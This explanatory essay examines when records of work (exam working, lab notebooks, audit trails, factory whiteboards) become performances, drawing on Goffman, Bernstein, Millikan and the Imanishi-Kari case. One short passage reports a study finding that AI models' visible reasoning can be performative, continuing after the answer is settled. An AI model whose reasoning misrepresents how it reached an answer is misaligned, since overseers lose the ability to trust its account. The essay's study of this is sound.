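# Displays of Work as Evidence: When Showing the Process Becomes a Performance

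## What is a record of work, and when does it become a performance?

A process record is anything kept or shown as evidence of how a person or machine did a piece of work. Examples include laboratory notebooks, audit files, webcam footage of an exam, time-lapse videos of a drawing and software logs of a computer's activity. People ask for these records when they cannot tell what they want to know from the finished work. A correct exam answer, for example, does not show who worked it out. In *Making Transparency Transparent*, the management scholar Ethan Bernstein reviewed research on observation at work and found that observers' attention had shifted from an organisation's results to the detailed activities of the people inside it.

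When workers are asked for a record of their work, they know that someone wants to see it. Once such a record earns marks, pay or trust, they can produce it to satisfy its reader, and it may then reveal little about the work.

A pupil has to multiply 36 by 25. She notices that 25 is a quarter of 100, so she takes a quarter of 36, multiplies by 100, and gets 900 within a couple of seconds. But her teacher gives marks for working, so she writes out the long multiplication she learned in class: 36 × 5 = 180, 36 × 20 = 720, and 180 + 720 = 900. The working is correct, but it doesn't show how she got the answer.

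Her written steps are an account, which is what a worker says or writes about the work during or after it. A trace is a mark that the work leaves as a by-product, such as a roughened patch where the pupil rubbed something out, an instrument's printout or the time stamp on a file. The sociologist Erving Goffman (1959), in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, made much the same distinction between the expressions people "give", mainly in words, and those they "give off", seemingly without meaning to. He also argued that observers prefer the second sort. On the Shetland island where he did fieldwork, a crofter's wife would listen politely to a guest's compliments on her cooking while watching how fast he ate.

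People learn that others check them this way. Islanders enjoyed watching through the window as a visitor put on a sociable expression just before reaching the door, so some visitors put it on a long way from the house. Goffman thought each side could keep adjusting to the other indefinitely, but that the observer would usually keep the advantage, because people are better at spotting faked spontaneity than at faking it. He was writing about faces and manners, and his conclusion may not hold for records that software can generate.

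Somebody makes a staged record to satisfy its reader, and it would look much the same if the work had gone differently. The pupil's long multiplication is a staged record, though she has not lied to anyone, because as far as she knows, this is what "show your working" means. The worker writes a reconstruction afterwards, putting the work in a tidier order than it had. If the pupil had tried two methods that failed, rubbed them out and written up the one that succeeded, the page would show a method she really used but would wrongly suggest that she went straight to it.

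### Would the record have looked different?

We can test any process record by asking whether it would look different if the worker had done the work differently. If the pupil had used a calculator under the desk and then filled in the steps, her page would look the same, so it is no evidence that she didn't use one. But the page would probably look different if she had never learned long multiplication, so it is decent evidence that she can do it. A staged record is enough for a teacher who only wants to know that.

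So the test needs a named alternative, and it is easy to name the wrong one. Forensic scientists face a similar problem. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, distinguishes between where a trace came from and what somebody did. Fibres on a suspect's sleeve may well come from the victim's jumper even if the suspect did not attack anyone. Handwriting is likewise good evidence of who held the pencil, but it shows little about who did the thinking. A log entry can establish that somebody's account opened a document without establishing that anybody read it.

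### The test in numbers

Few records are worthless and few are conclusive. The likelihood ratio puts a number on where a record falls between the two:

likelihood ratio = P(record | work done as described) / P(record | work not done so)

P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given that". The top of the fraction is the chance of seeing this record if the work went as described, and the bottom is the chance of seeing it if it did not. A ratio of 1 means the record is equally likely either way, and a thoroughly staged record has a ratio close to 1. The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts to assess the strength of their evidence in the same way, by asking how much more probable their observations would be under one proposition than under the other.

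Getting from the ratio to a degree of confidence takes one more ingredient, the odds before anyone looked at the record. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets it out, is:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose an online gallery asks everyone who submits a drawing for a video of themselves making it. Sixty per cent of real artists can show one, but only 1% of impostors can, so real artists are 60 times as likely to have one (0.60 / 0.01). If the gallery starts from even odds, a video raises the odds that the person is a real artist to 60 to 1, or about 98% confidence. Then a cheap tool for generating such videos lets 30% of impostors show one. Sixty per cent of real artists still can, so the ratio falls to 2 (0.60 / 0.30), and confidence after seeing a video falls to 67%.

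The videos may look as convincing as before, but impostors can now get one more easily, and nobody can learn that by studying a video more closely.

The starting odds matter just as much. Suppose that only one submission in a hundred is genuine. A ratio of 60 then gives odds of 60 to 99, or 38% confidence, and a ratio of 2 gives about 2%. The prosecutor's fallacy ignores the starting odds and concludes that if only 1% of impostors could show such a video, there is only a 1% chance that this person is an impostor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the fallacy with a blood sample that would match 5% of people unconnected with a crime. If the defendant had a 1% chance of being the source before the test, a match raises the chance to about 17%, not the 95% that the fallacy would give.

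A missing record is also evidence. In the invented gallery, 40% of real artists have no video. Before the tool arrives, not having a video lowers the probability that someone is a real artist from 50% to 29%, and some of the people this counts against are honest artists who never thought to film themselves.

Adding a second record helps only if an impostor would have to fake it separately. Suppose a sheet of rough sketches has a ratio of 10 on its own. Together with the video, it would give a ratio of 600 if the two were independent. If the tool that generates the video also generates the sketches, the sketches add next to nothing. In the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, the prosecution multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard and a moustache as if they were independent, although men with beards often have moustaches. It arrived at a figure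 of one couple in 12 million. The jury convicted them, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict, partly because of this error.

### Five ways in which record and work separate

A worker can select what to show, reconstruct the work afterwards, act for the observer, fabricate the record, or move the real work out of sight. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) found several of these together in a factory in southern China, then the second largest producer of mobile phones in the world. Management had designed the factory for visibility, with sight lines running the length of the floor, hat colours marking everyone's role, and a whiteboard at each line displaying hourly output. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born undergraduates on the lines as ordinary recruits, and only three senior managers knew. Over eleven working days, the students gathered about 800 hours of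 observation, much of it about what their workmates taught them to hide.

A record of work can be selective without containing a false statement. Goffman observed that people who offer a product tend to show only the polished final version, after correcting their errors and hiding the signs of correction. Selection also affects which standards people maintain. If customers can see how fast a service is but not how good it is, the provider is likely to sacrifice quality before speed. Goffman drew on both research and colourful memoirs, so his book is better evidence that such things happen than of how often they do.

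Reconstruction is often innocent, and can even be a courtesy to the reader. Goffman cites officials who disliked dictating reports to a stenographer because they wanted to fix the flaws before anyone, let alone a superior, saw the text. The final report could be completely accurate and still not reveal how many mistakes its author had made along the way.

Acting for the observer is harder to catch, because the observer sees the work being done. At the phone factory, the official method was to attach bar-code labels to the boards one at a time, with both hands, and then take every board out again to scan it. The operators preferred to scan the labels while they were still on the roll, and one of the undercover students estimated that their method was at least four times as fast. The student's trainer switched to the official method when an overseer hovered and switched back when the line got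 busy. An inspector who watched for an hour would have described that hour accurately but misunderstood how the job was normally done.

Performing also takes effort away from the work. Goffman cites Sartre's example of a pupil who tries so hard to look attentive that he stops hearing the lesson. He also quotes an account of a wartime shipyard where men tightened already-tight bolts as the foreman approached. In the phone factory, Bernstein noticed that output fell while managers actively supervised a line.

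The whiteboards are a case of fabrication. One student noticed that the man who filled in the hourly figure always wrote 240, without looking at the screen showing the actual count. The man explained that managers came over to complain whenever the count differed from the target, and that the line always reached its total by the end of the day anyway. Even if that was true, the figures were worthless as a record of any particular hour, because he wrote 240 whether the hour was slow or fast.

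The rules allowed one operator per station, but one student counted 17 people at 13 stations. The line could not meet its targets without the extra workers. Before an important visitor arrived, someone led them to a rest area, so the visitor saw only the permitted number of people and could not tell that the line depended on the others.

Goffman distinguishes the front region, where people give a performance, from the back region, where the impression they create out front is "knowingly contradicted as a matter of course". His best example is a Shetland hotel. Guests in the dining room received neat pats of butter, some of which the kitchen staff had rerolled from the leftovers of earlier meals. The managers and maids quarrelled daily over whether to keep the door between the two rooms shut. A demand for process records is in effect a demand to open that door, but the back region may not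 disappear when it opens. The phone factory had almost no walls, so its workers made a back region using lookouts and warnings. The long sight lines helped them, since they could see a manager coming from far away.

### The factory behind a curtain

Bernstein returned in 2009 to run an experiment. He had planned to make the lines even more visible. But after engineers hung a single curtain between two lines, an operator told one of two new undercover students that the crew could be much more productive with curtains all the way round, and Bernstein decided to test her idea instead. Sixteen lines making nearly identical USB data cards each ran two shifts, giving 32 line-shifts. Two randomly chosen lines, or four line-shifts, worked inside a curtain for five months, and the other 28 line-shifts served as controls.

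The four line-shifts averaged 216 defect-free units an hour before the curtain and 240 after it, while the controls went from 219 to 218. Bernstein puts the gain at as much as 10–15%. His more detailed models, which allow for lasting differences between lines, give a smaller but still statistically significant gain of about 15 to 17 units an hour, or 7–8%.

The night shift's results count against explaining the rise in output by the Hawthorne effect, in which workers try harder because they know researchers are studying them. The night shift believed the curtain was there for something the day shift was doing, yet its output rose more (from 212 to 247) than the day shift's (from 220 to 233). The comparison is a less clean control than it seems, because crews swapped between shifts every month or so.

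Operators credited the improvement about equally to three changes: they could adjust the line when something went wrong, they could try out new ideas before having to defend them, and they lost less time to interruptions and hiding. The rise in output therefore doesn't show exactly how much the acting had reduced it. The curtained crews also kept two records of their output. They moved their whiteboards outside the curtains and went on smoothing the hourly figures for passers-by, but inside they set up monitors with the true running count because they needed to know it.

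Bernstein called his result the "transparency paradox": making workers easier to observe can leave managers understanding less. The curtain hid only the workers' activities. Managers could still follow every line's output and quality through the computer system, so the result is not a case against observation in general. The workers earned a flat rate per shift, and what they hid was mostly faster ways of working; a crew with idleness to hide might have used the same curtain to do less. The study covered one factory, where whole crews shared the privacy. The effect may differ for individuals, since Bernstein cites supermarket cashiers who sped up when they were in sight of faster colleagues. He also couldn't take the curtains down to see whether output fell back, because the factory would not disturb its lines in the busy season.

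Other field experiments have had mixed results. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) worked with a German bakery chain of 145 stores whose staff had to log many details of their work, including whether they had smiled at customers. The chain dropped two unpopular checklists in a randomly chosen half of its stores, and sales there rose by 2.7%. The change raised sales by 5% in stores where regional managers had predicted it would work, and had no effect in the rest. The firm later abolished one of the checklists everywhere and reinstated the other. Friebel and colleagues also list randomised trials in which monitoring improved performance, including one at a call-centre company where suspected bad calls fell when the company raised its declared rate of checking.

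These trials measure how well people perform their work, but a record can mislead its reader whether or not it makes people work harder. The undercover month at the phone factory is better evidence on whether a record misleads. Managers there could see every station clearly but were mistaken about how their workers made phones.

### The records that AI systems leave

Visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that an AI model writes before its answer. It reads like an account of how the model reached that answer. But in *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found cases of performative reasoning, in which a model keeps deliberating after it has internally settled on its answer.

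An agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files and running commands. The person who set the task often sees only the result.

A run log is the record that the software around an agent keeps of the agent's actions. The agent does not write the log, so the entries are traces.

A work report is the agent's own account of what it did. A reader who has the run log can compare the report with it.

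## Do laboratory notebooks show how research was done?

A laboratory notebook is a researcher's working record of each experiment's setup, the instrument readings and how the researcher interpreted them. People outside the laboratory rarely read it. They read the published paper instead, which the researchers wrote after most of the work was over.

In a 1963 BBC radio talk, published as *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the immunologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar argued that the scientific paper is a fraud because it "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work. He did not mean that scientists get their facts wrong.

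In the results section of a typical biology paper, Medawar wrote, scientists are expected to list facts without discussing what they mean, and to pretend that their minds were empty vessels into which information happened to flow. They wait until the discussion at the end to ask whether the facts add up to anything. Medawar traced this format to induction, the idea (he blamed John Stuart Mill) that theories grow out of unprejudiced observation. He thought that nobody works like that. Scientists start with an expectation, which determines the experiments they run and the observations they treat as relevant. They get their hypotheses by guesswork or inspiration, then use logic to work out what a hypothesis predicts and test it. A paper that omits the guess therefore doesn't explain why the experiments were done.

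The orthodox paper is therefore a reconstruction, and editors often insist on the format. Medawar wanted authors to put the discussion first and admit what they had expected. He followed this advice in his talk, presenting his claim as a hypothesis and leaving later speakers to supply the evidence. He argued from his experience as a scientist and had not compared a sample of papers with the work behind them.

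Scientific papers have since moved some way towards the format Medawar wanted. In *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, Howitt and Wilson (2014) observed that papers are increasingly written as tests of a hypothesis. But researchers may have framed the hypothesis after seeing the results, and a printed paper looks the same either way. If they did, the new format is as misleading as the old one. It may even be worse, because an experiment can't refute a hypothesis that was written to fit its results.

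Howitt and Wilson worried that students learn from papers and textbooks that research runs in a straight line. They wanted schools and universities to offer more research exercises that could fail, a proposal that Imperial College London's *How should we teach the fact that science is messy?* (2014) warmly endorsed. Tregoning's *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?* (2026) describes how papers lose the order in which the work was done. The data in a paper's first figure often come from the last experiment, and some of the data may come from separate studies by different people at different times. Reviewers also ask for "one last experiment" to complete the story. Tregoning, who works on infectious disease, doubts that the format will change and suggests that scientists talk about the process elsewhere, at conferences or in blogs.

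If a paper is a reconstruction, the laboratory notebook is the obvious place to look for the real sequence of events. Historians have studied such notebooks, and their findings have sometimes embarrassed famous scientists.

### Millikan's oil drops

The American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching tiny drops of oil between two electrically charged plates. He calculated a drop's charge from how fast it rose and fell. He reported that every charge was a whole multiple of one smallest amount, called e, and the work helped him win a Nobel Prize. Felix Ehrenhaft, a rival in Vienna, thought he had found charges smaller than e, so it mattered a good deal whether all of Millikan's drops fit the pattern.

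In his 1913 paper, Millikan reported 58 drops and said they were not a selected group but all the drops he had experimented on over 60 consecutive days. Caltech has published a facsimile of the two notebooks behind the paper, which run from October 1911 to April 1912 and are the only ones he kept among his papers. The historian Gerald Holton analysed them in a 1978 article. According to *Flirting with Fraud*, a history of science teaching resource from the SHiPS Resource Center, the notebooks record 175 drops, so only about a third reached the paper.

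Millikan apparently calculated e for each drop as he went along and compared it with the value he expected. On the critical reading, he used this comparison to decide which drops to keep, then presented those drops as evidence for the theory. The SHiPS Resource Center quotes the physicist and historian Allan Franklin on the "disquieting notion" that Millikan had analysed his data selectively to support his preconceptions. The Online Ethics Center's *The Millikan Case* adds that Millikan only sometimes told readers he was leaving drops out.

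Millikan's defenders include the physicist David Goodstein, whose *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2000) points out that the 1913 paper also describes the 58 drops as those on which Millikan had made a complete series of observations. On this reading, Millikan left out the others because he had abandoned them partway or had reason to distrust them, not because he wanted to hide them. Franklin's recalculation also helps Millikan's case. He found that including the missing drops would have changed the value of e very little and mainly made it look less precise.

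The figure of one third makes the omission look worse than it was. The notebooks cover about six months, while Millikan's claim covered 60 days, so many of the 175 drops may fall outside that period. Still, the notebooks show that he had measurements he did not publish, which readers could not have learned from the sentence about 60 days.

The notebooks are much weaker evidence of why he left drops out. Suppose a draught disturbs a drop and the calculated charge comes out odd. A careful experimenter would discard the drop, but so would one protecting a theory. The notebook might look the same in both cases, so it would barely favour either explanation. Evidence that he had judged a drop faulty before working out its charge would help, but that is hard to establish because he tended to calculate as he went along.

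### In defence of the tidy version

Medawar assumed that readers are worse off with a tidied account. The software engineers Parnas and Clements disagreed. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), they argued that designers should openly write up their work as if it had gone more sensibly than it did.

Parnas and Clements first explained why nobody designs software in a perfectly rational order. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Designers learn important details only after they start building, and then have to backtrack. Requirements change, people make mistakes, and some designers take on a project to try out a favourite idea. Parnas and Clements thought even the small worked examples in textbooks had been polished until each showed what its author "wishes he had done, not what actually did happen".

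They advised designers to write the documents that an ideal process would have produced, in the ideal order. If information is missing, the designers mark the gap and carry on. If they find an error, they correct it and revise every later document that depended on it. When they change the program years afterwards, they rewrite the documents as if the change had been part of the original design. The documents are therefore deliberately useless as evidence of the order in which anything happened.

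Parnas and Clements compared this to mathematics, where a first proof is often tortuous and people publish a simpler one later. Readers of a proof want to know whether the theorem is true, and maintainers of a program want to understand how it works, "not to relive their discovery". They criticized documentation that follows the author's train of thought because nobody can find anything in it. Their evidence for the method was a 1978 requirements document from one of their own projects, which testers were still using years later. That is encouraging, but it is one example, and they had no comparison project that kept its documents in the order things happened.

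Parnas and Clements wanted to keep some of the history. They recorded every design alternative they had considered and rejected, with the reasons, because a maintainer years later is likely to ask why nobody did it another way. This record is still an account of the work rather than a trace left by it, but it includes the part of the history that their readers would miss most.

A reconstruction of this kind deceives people only if someone presents it as a history. Parnas and Clements avoided this by putting the word "fake" in their title. Their defence works less well for experimental science, where the history is part of the evidence. A program runs equally well whether its designers thought of the structure first or last, but a reader of an experiment needs to know whether the hypothesis came before the data and how many other measurements the researcher set aside. People still argue about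 Millikan's sentence about the 60 days because it was a statement about the history of his experiment.

### The Imanishi-Kari case

The same confusion between a reconstruction and a history nearly ended the career of the scientist Thereza Imanishi-Kari. The fullest source on the case is *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996), in which a panel of the US Department of Health and Human Services' Departmental Appeals Board decided her appeal.

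In April 1986, the journal *Cell* published a paper by the laboratories of Thereza Imanishi-Kari and David Baltimore at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers reported that, in mice carrying an antibody gene from another strain, the foreign gene changed the antibodies that the mice made from their own genes. Imanishi-Kari was mainly responsible for the serology, the tests that identified the antibodies.

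That May, Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, looked through a notebook that a departed colleague had left for her. Seventeen pages seemed to her inconsistent with the paper. Scientists at Tufts University and MIT looked into her concerns and found no misconduct. A panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found errors serious enough to need published corrections, but again no misconduct.

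Meanwhile, a congressional subcommittee subpoenaed the laboratory data in 1988 and asked the Secret Service, whose document examiners usually study items such as counterfeit currency and false identity papers, to examine the notebooks. In October 1994, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the department's misconduct investigator, concluded in a 231-page report that Imanishi-Kari had intentionally fabricated and falsified data. ORI and the department's debarring official proposed barring her from federal grants and contracts for ten years.

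She appealed. Two members of the appeals board and an independent virologist held a six-week hearing, where she could cross-examine the witnesses against her for the first time. They had more than 70 original notebooks and a 6,500-page transcript to work from. In June 1996 they decided that ORI had not proved any of its charges.

Much of the dispute concerned a single binder, known as the I-1 notebook. ORI accepted that the questioned data in it, if real, were enough to support the paper. The traces in the binder were strips of paper tape printed with radioactivity counts from machines called gamma counters. Imanishi-Kari had pasted the strips onto pages and added the accounts by hand, as headings, notes and dates.

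### What the Secret Service found

The examiners had several ways to determine when a machine had printed the tapes and when Imanishi-Kari had assembled the pages. Nobody suggested that the tapes were forgeries.

Some tapes on her pages dated 1985 had a greenish tint. The examiners found no green tape dated later than January 1984 in anyone else's notebook. The ink on her green tapes matched the ink on much older tapes, but not the ink on tapes that other people had dated to the same weeks. The examiners inferred that she had put false dates on old tapes.

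They also found that pages dated 1984 were on the same kind of pad paper, with the same formulas of ballpoint ink, as pages from 1986. They used an electrostatic device to see the faint dents that a pen leaves on the sheet below. Some pages dated 1984 had dents from writing dated 1986, lined up with the edges. They took this to mean that both sheets were still on the pad when she wrote the page dated 1986, and that she wrote the page dated 1984 afterward. If so, she had produced some of her 1984 records after the paper came out.

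### Why the panel rejected it

The most important of the panel's four reasons was that the examiners had misunderstood what kind of record they were looking at. One of them, John Hargett, testified that he understood I-1 to be a chronological notebook that Imanishi-Kari had kept as she did the experiments. This seems to have come from a letter by her former lawyer. The lawyer agreed that the notebooks were "contemporaneous", but explained that, strictly speaking, only the counter printouts and X-rays were, and that she had made all the handwritten entries after the experiment in question.

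The binder's real history was messier. Imanishi-Kari kept a spiral notebook for procedures and some dates. When a counter printed a tape, she usually wrote on it which materials she had used, seldom dated it, and left it loose or put it in a folder. She pasted tapes onto pages when she needed them for a paper or a grant application, or when she "couldn't stand the mess" in her office. The dates she added were often estimates. Baltimore remembered that tapes yellowed on her window sill and that she could find the right one as quickly as if it were in a notebook. Other colleagues gave similar descriptions, and the two former members of her laboratory who testified for ORI did not contradict them.

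She put the binder together only in 1988, after the subpoena, because a lawyer advised her to make the material easier for others to follow. She took the spiral notebook apart and distributed its pages among the related experiments. This is roughly what Parnas and Clements recommend doing for a maintainer. The panel did not believe she had meant to pass this off as the original order. Anyone who had worked in her laboratory could have contradicted her, and some pages had already gone to NIH as photocopies with the spiral binding visible.

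Given that, the tests on the pages are much weaker evidence of fabrication. Even if they showed that she wrote a page in 1986, she could have invented the data that year, or collected them in 1984 and pasted them up two years later. The tests were a reasonable way to check when a page was written, but they couldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

The panel's second reason was that the examiners had no standard for a normal notebook. With a banknote or a birth certificate, they could get a genuine one and compare. Here they started with 26 notebooks from MIT researchers and eventually had about 62. Some were bound volumes with numbered pages in date order. Others were folders of loose papers with dates years apart, or partly used pads. At first the examiners also considered using a notebook by Imanishi-Kari's colleague Moema Reis as a standard, but they set it aside because it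 had some of the same oddities as I-1. The panel warned that this could become self-fulfilling, since removing every notebook that resembles the suspect one makes the suspect one look abnormal.

Third, the examiners did not know what the experiments were for, because they had deliberately avoided the science to stay objective. But the science explained why I-1 had an unusual number of tapes cut into small strips. Imanishi-Kari often needed to compare several tests on the same samples, so she cut up the tapes to line up the results.

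The fourth reason was that each test had limits, which the examiners acknowledged. The green tapes are the best example because they bear on the age of the data, not just of the page. To infer that no counter at MIT printed on green tape in 1985, an examiner would need most of that year's tapes. Students generally took their notebooks when they left, and many researchers copied out the numbers and threw the tape away. A supplier recalled that green tape had disappeared around 1983 or 1984, but MIT could have been using up old rolls after that. The ink comparisons depended on the assumption that tapes with the same layout and typeface came from the same printer, but different printers had the same typeface, and the building manager swapped them when they broke down, without keeping a record.

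The dents also had possible innocent explanations, such as someone stacking loose pages neatly or folding a blank sheet back over one that already had writing on it. Hargett conceded that if the dents had been his only evidence, "we wouldn't be here today". His colleague Larry Stewart called the pad-paper evidence marginally significant by itself, and admitted that he sometimes used old pads with "cobwebs" on them.

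Stewart's main argument was that the tests all pointed the same way. The panel replied that individually insignificant tests do not necessarily become significant when combined. Weak evidence can add up when the pieces are independent, but these were not. The pad, the pen and the dents all concerned when she wrote the pages, so her writing pages up late could explain all three. The tape comparisons also shared a weakness, since most of the tapes were missing.

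ORI's statistical evidence also failed to persuade the panel. ORI's main statistician concluded from patterns in the numbers that some of the data were fabricated, but the panel found that he had not justified his assumptions about what genuine data from these experiments should look like. ORI's second statistician said he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone.

### Is a messy record more believable?

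The panel also looked at what the suspect pages contained. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who testified for ORI, had said that people who fake experiments produce data that are "generally too accurate" and "too sharp". The panel counted this against ORI's case, because many of the questioned pages had conflicting or bizarre results. Most of the supposedly fabricated data did not appear in the paper. ORI claimed that Imanishi-Kari had invented one page of very poor results with a chemical to support a story that the chemical had worked badly for a time. She had also supposedly fabricated another set of results, perhaps as late as 1988. Those results were inexplicable at the time, although later research may have explained them.

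ORI answered that she had been in a hurry and had to make her invented data fit pages other people had already seen. The panel pointed out that it is as easy to write down a good number as a bad one. It thought most of the alterations without an apparent motive looked like the untidiness of "real life".

Messiness does not prove that a notebook is genuine, because anyone who has heard Gilbert's remark can add crossings-out and a coffee stain. The panel considered whether Imanishi-Kari had cleverly avoided making the data too perfect, but it saw no reason why she would then invent results that raised awkward new questions about her own work. Such results are better evidence than untidiness, because a forger would have a reason to leave them out. But only a scientist who understands the experiment can judge which results would have hurt her case.

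Tidiness is no more reliable as a sign of how research was done. I-1 drew suspicion partly because someone had tidied it into a binder, which led examiners to expect a chronological diary. A heap of folders would not have created that expectation. The many orderly notebooks in the comparison set were not necessarily more accurate, since the panel noted that no one had checked whether their dates were correct.

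The examiners' own records showed how hard it is to reconstruct work from notes. Stewart did not always fill in worksheets for his ink analyses and sometimes relied on notes he called "cryptic". The existing worksheets had alterations and omissions, and many of the original test plates had since broken or faded. When a lawyer asked how he knew he had run a particular control, he said, "It's my own knowledge." He thought he could explain his results from the sheets, but that nobody else should try to interpret them. Imanishi-Kari had said much the same about her notes. Unlike her, the examiners had known from the start that they were preparing for litigation.

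The panel did not conclude that the examiners were wrong, and Stewart had repeated the critical tests and got the same results. Repeating the work is a way to check a result when the record is bad. Imanishi-Kari had long offered to let doubters come to her laboratory and repeat the experiments, but as far as the panel knew, nobody had accepted.

The panel cleared her of the charges but did not authenticate every page. It described the *Cell* paper as "rife with errors of all sorts" and accepted that some oddities might never be explained. It could not rule out that she had made some of the changes in 1988, knowing what the investigators were looking for. The forensic tests could not distinguish such changes from those she made while sorting her data years earlier.

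### What electronic notebooks change

An electronic laboratory notebook is software in which researchers write entries and attach files. It typically adds a time stamp whenever someone saves an entry, and keeps the old version when someone edits it. The Secret Service spent hundreds of hours on the notebook I-1, much of that time trying to establish when Imanishi-Kari wrote certain pages, which it could have looked up in an electronic notebook.

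But the answer would have settled very little, since Imanishi-Kari never claimed to have written the pages in 1984. Connecting the counter directly to the notebook would be more useful, because each set of readings would be recorded with the time and the machine it came from. Nobody would then have needed to compare shades of green. The system would also have automatically logged who used the counters, a record nobody at MIT kept. If a researcher instead copies the numbers in by hand, or uploads a file a month later, the time stamp shows when she did that, but it doesn't date the readings any better than the paste on Imanishi-Kari's tapes did.

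A record of access would also have helped. The investigators apparently didn't inventory the comparison notebooks or log who handled them before they reached the Secret Service. The panel found it disturbing that green tapes might have gone missing in that time. Software can log each time someone opens or deletes a file, as long as the people under suspicion don't control the log.

Version histories also make it easier to keep both a tidy record and a true one. Imanishi-Kari was trying to help when she made the binder, but she had to take her spiral notebook apart to do it, which destroyed the original order. An electronic notebook can keep the raw entries in sequence while the researcher arranges copies by topic. Bernstein's curtained crews also kept two records, but with an electronic notebook an investigator could see both.

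Millikan wrote down the drops he left out, with their measurements. The dispute is over his reasons, so time stamps would not have settled it. An electronic notebook would preserve a discarded measurement as well as Millikan's paper notebooks did, if the researcher entered it. It would include the reason for discarding it only if the researcher typed one, and that would still be the researcher's own account.

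It may also matter that other people can open an electronic notebook at any time. Baltimore told the panel that in the mid-1980s a scientist's notes were "more a personal crutch than a public document", but that by the time of the hearing scientists kept records partly with the thought that they might become public. Old notebooks are valuable to historians partly because their owners didn't expect historians to read them. Baltimore had also known scientists who kept their notes on paper towels. If a researcher still does that and types up the week's results on Friday afternoon, the notebook's time stamps will correctly show when the results were entered, but not when the experiments were done.

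## Do audit trails show that the checking took place?

Thereza Imanishi-Kari made her laboratory notes for her own use, and investigators read them only after somebody doubted her, whereas auditors know from the start that a stranger may read their records. An audit is an independent check of an organisation's accounts or activities, and an audit trail is the series of records that lets someone who wasn't there follow the check afterwards. In a company audit, the trail should lead from a figure in the published accounts back to the contracts and invoices behind it. It should also show who tested the figure, when, and who reviewed the test.

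Sailors keep a ship's log partly so that, after an accident, they can show an inquiry where the ship was and what it was doing. But they also need the log to navigate, and a navigator who invents positions may run aground. Audit papers have a similar practical use during the audit, because managers rely on what their juniors wrote down. Once the auditors have signed their report, the most likely reader of the papers is an inspector.

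Inspectors usually can't repeat the work months later, so they examine the file instead. An auditor who did a test but didn't record it then looks the same as one who skipped it. Staff therefore learn to write everything down, which is mostly a good habit. But they also learn what a satisfactory file looks like, and can then produce one without doing the work.

### Why clinic records look "bad"

In the 1960s, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel and his colleague Egon Bittner tried to use patients' folders to learn how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. Much of the information they needed was missing or too vague to use. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), Garfinkel argued that the staff had good reasons for keeping records that researchers would consider bad.

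Garfinkel thought the clinic's staff kept a patient's folder like the file on a contract, so that if anyone asked, they could show that they had treated the patient as a clinic should. They couldn't know who would ask, or what about, so they wrote short, loosely worded notes that they could explain later in light of the question. A colleague who knew the clinic could fill in the gaps, but a researcher relying on the folders to learn how the clinic worked could not. The researcher needed something more like a bank statement, from which a stranger can reconstruct everything that happened.

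Longer forms might not have helped, because staff would have had to take time from patients to record details for some future study and would have gained little themselves. *Lest we remember*, a paper on how organisations forget, counts this study among the few that describe "an ecology of forgetting".

A folder of this kind is decent evidence that someone at the clinic took responsibility for a patient. It shows little about what happened in the consulting room, because staff could honestly write the same brief note after a useful session or a wasted one.

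Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* distinguishes the administrative records that nurses keep from the clinical ones. Nurses find the clinical records more useful in their work, but most of those don't end up in the patient's medical record, while most of the administrative ones do. Someone who later inspects the medical record therefore sees mainly the notes that nurses found less useful. *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* argues that a medical record also helps to shape the clinic it describes.

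### Power's "audit society"

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a similar argument about organisations in general. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he tried to explain the "explosion" of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. Hospitals, universities and factories had begun to undergo medical, teaching and environmental audits, many of them modelled on the audit of company accounts.

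Power began with the political reasons for audits. Governments were giving public bodies more freedom to run themselves, but ministers still had to answer for how the money was spent. Audits let ministers hand over the running of a hospital without seeming to lose control of it.

Few auditors can judge an operation or a lecture, and they could not attend them all. They check whether the hospital or university has a system for monitoring its own quality, and whether staff have followed it. An organisation with no such system will struggle to pass, however good its work is, so organisations write procedures, choose things to measure and ask staff to sign for each step. Power claimed that organisations make themselves auditable in this way. They create much of the evidence for the auditor to examine, although it seems to have existed already.

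Power thought auditing could go wrong in two opposite ways. Sometimes staff keep the paperwork separate from the work, which makes the record misleading. Power called this decoupling, and the man at the whiteboard in Bernstein's phone factory was doing it when he wrote 240 every hour. In other organisations, people give priority to whatever leaves the best record, which Power called colonisation. The record may then be accurate, but the work can get worse.

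He also had an explanation for why auditing survives its failures. Outsiders can rarely tell a good audit from a bad one until a company collapses. Critics then tend to blame the particular auditors rather than auditing itself and demand stricter audits, so the scandal leads to more auditing.

### Is there an audit society?

The accounting historian Josephine Maltby thought Power's argument relied more on rhetoric than on evidence. Maltby (2007), *There is no such thing as audit society*, reviews a 1994 paper in which Power made much of the same case. Power declined to define an audit in that paper, on the grounds that how people use the idea matters more than what audits "really" are. Maltby replied that almost anything called an audit would then support him, and gave the example of a personal trainer's website that offered customers an audit of their muscles.

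Power's historical account was also thin. He treated company audits as the model that the public sector later copied, but the English Exchequer was auditing accounts in the Middle Ages, long before limited companies existed. In the cotton companies of mid-nineteenth-century Oldham, small shareholders acted as amateur auditors, and local newspapers published the audited accounts. These investors relied heavily on the figures, so their audits were probably not an empty ritual.

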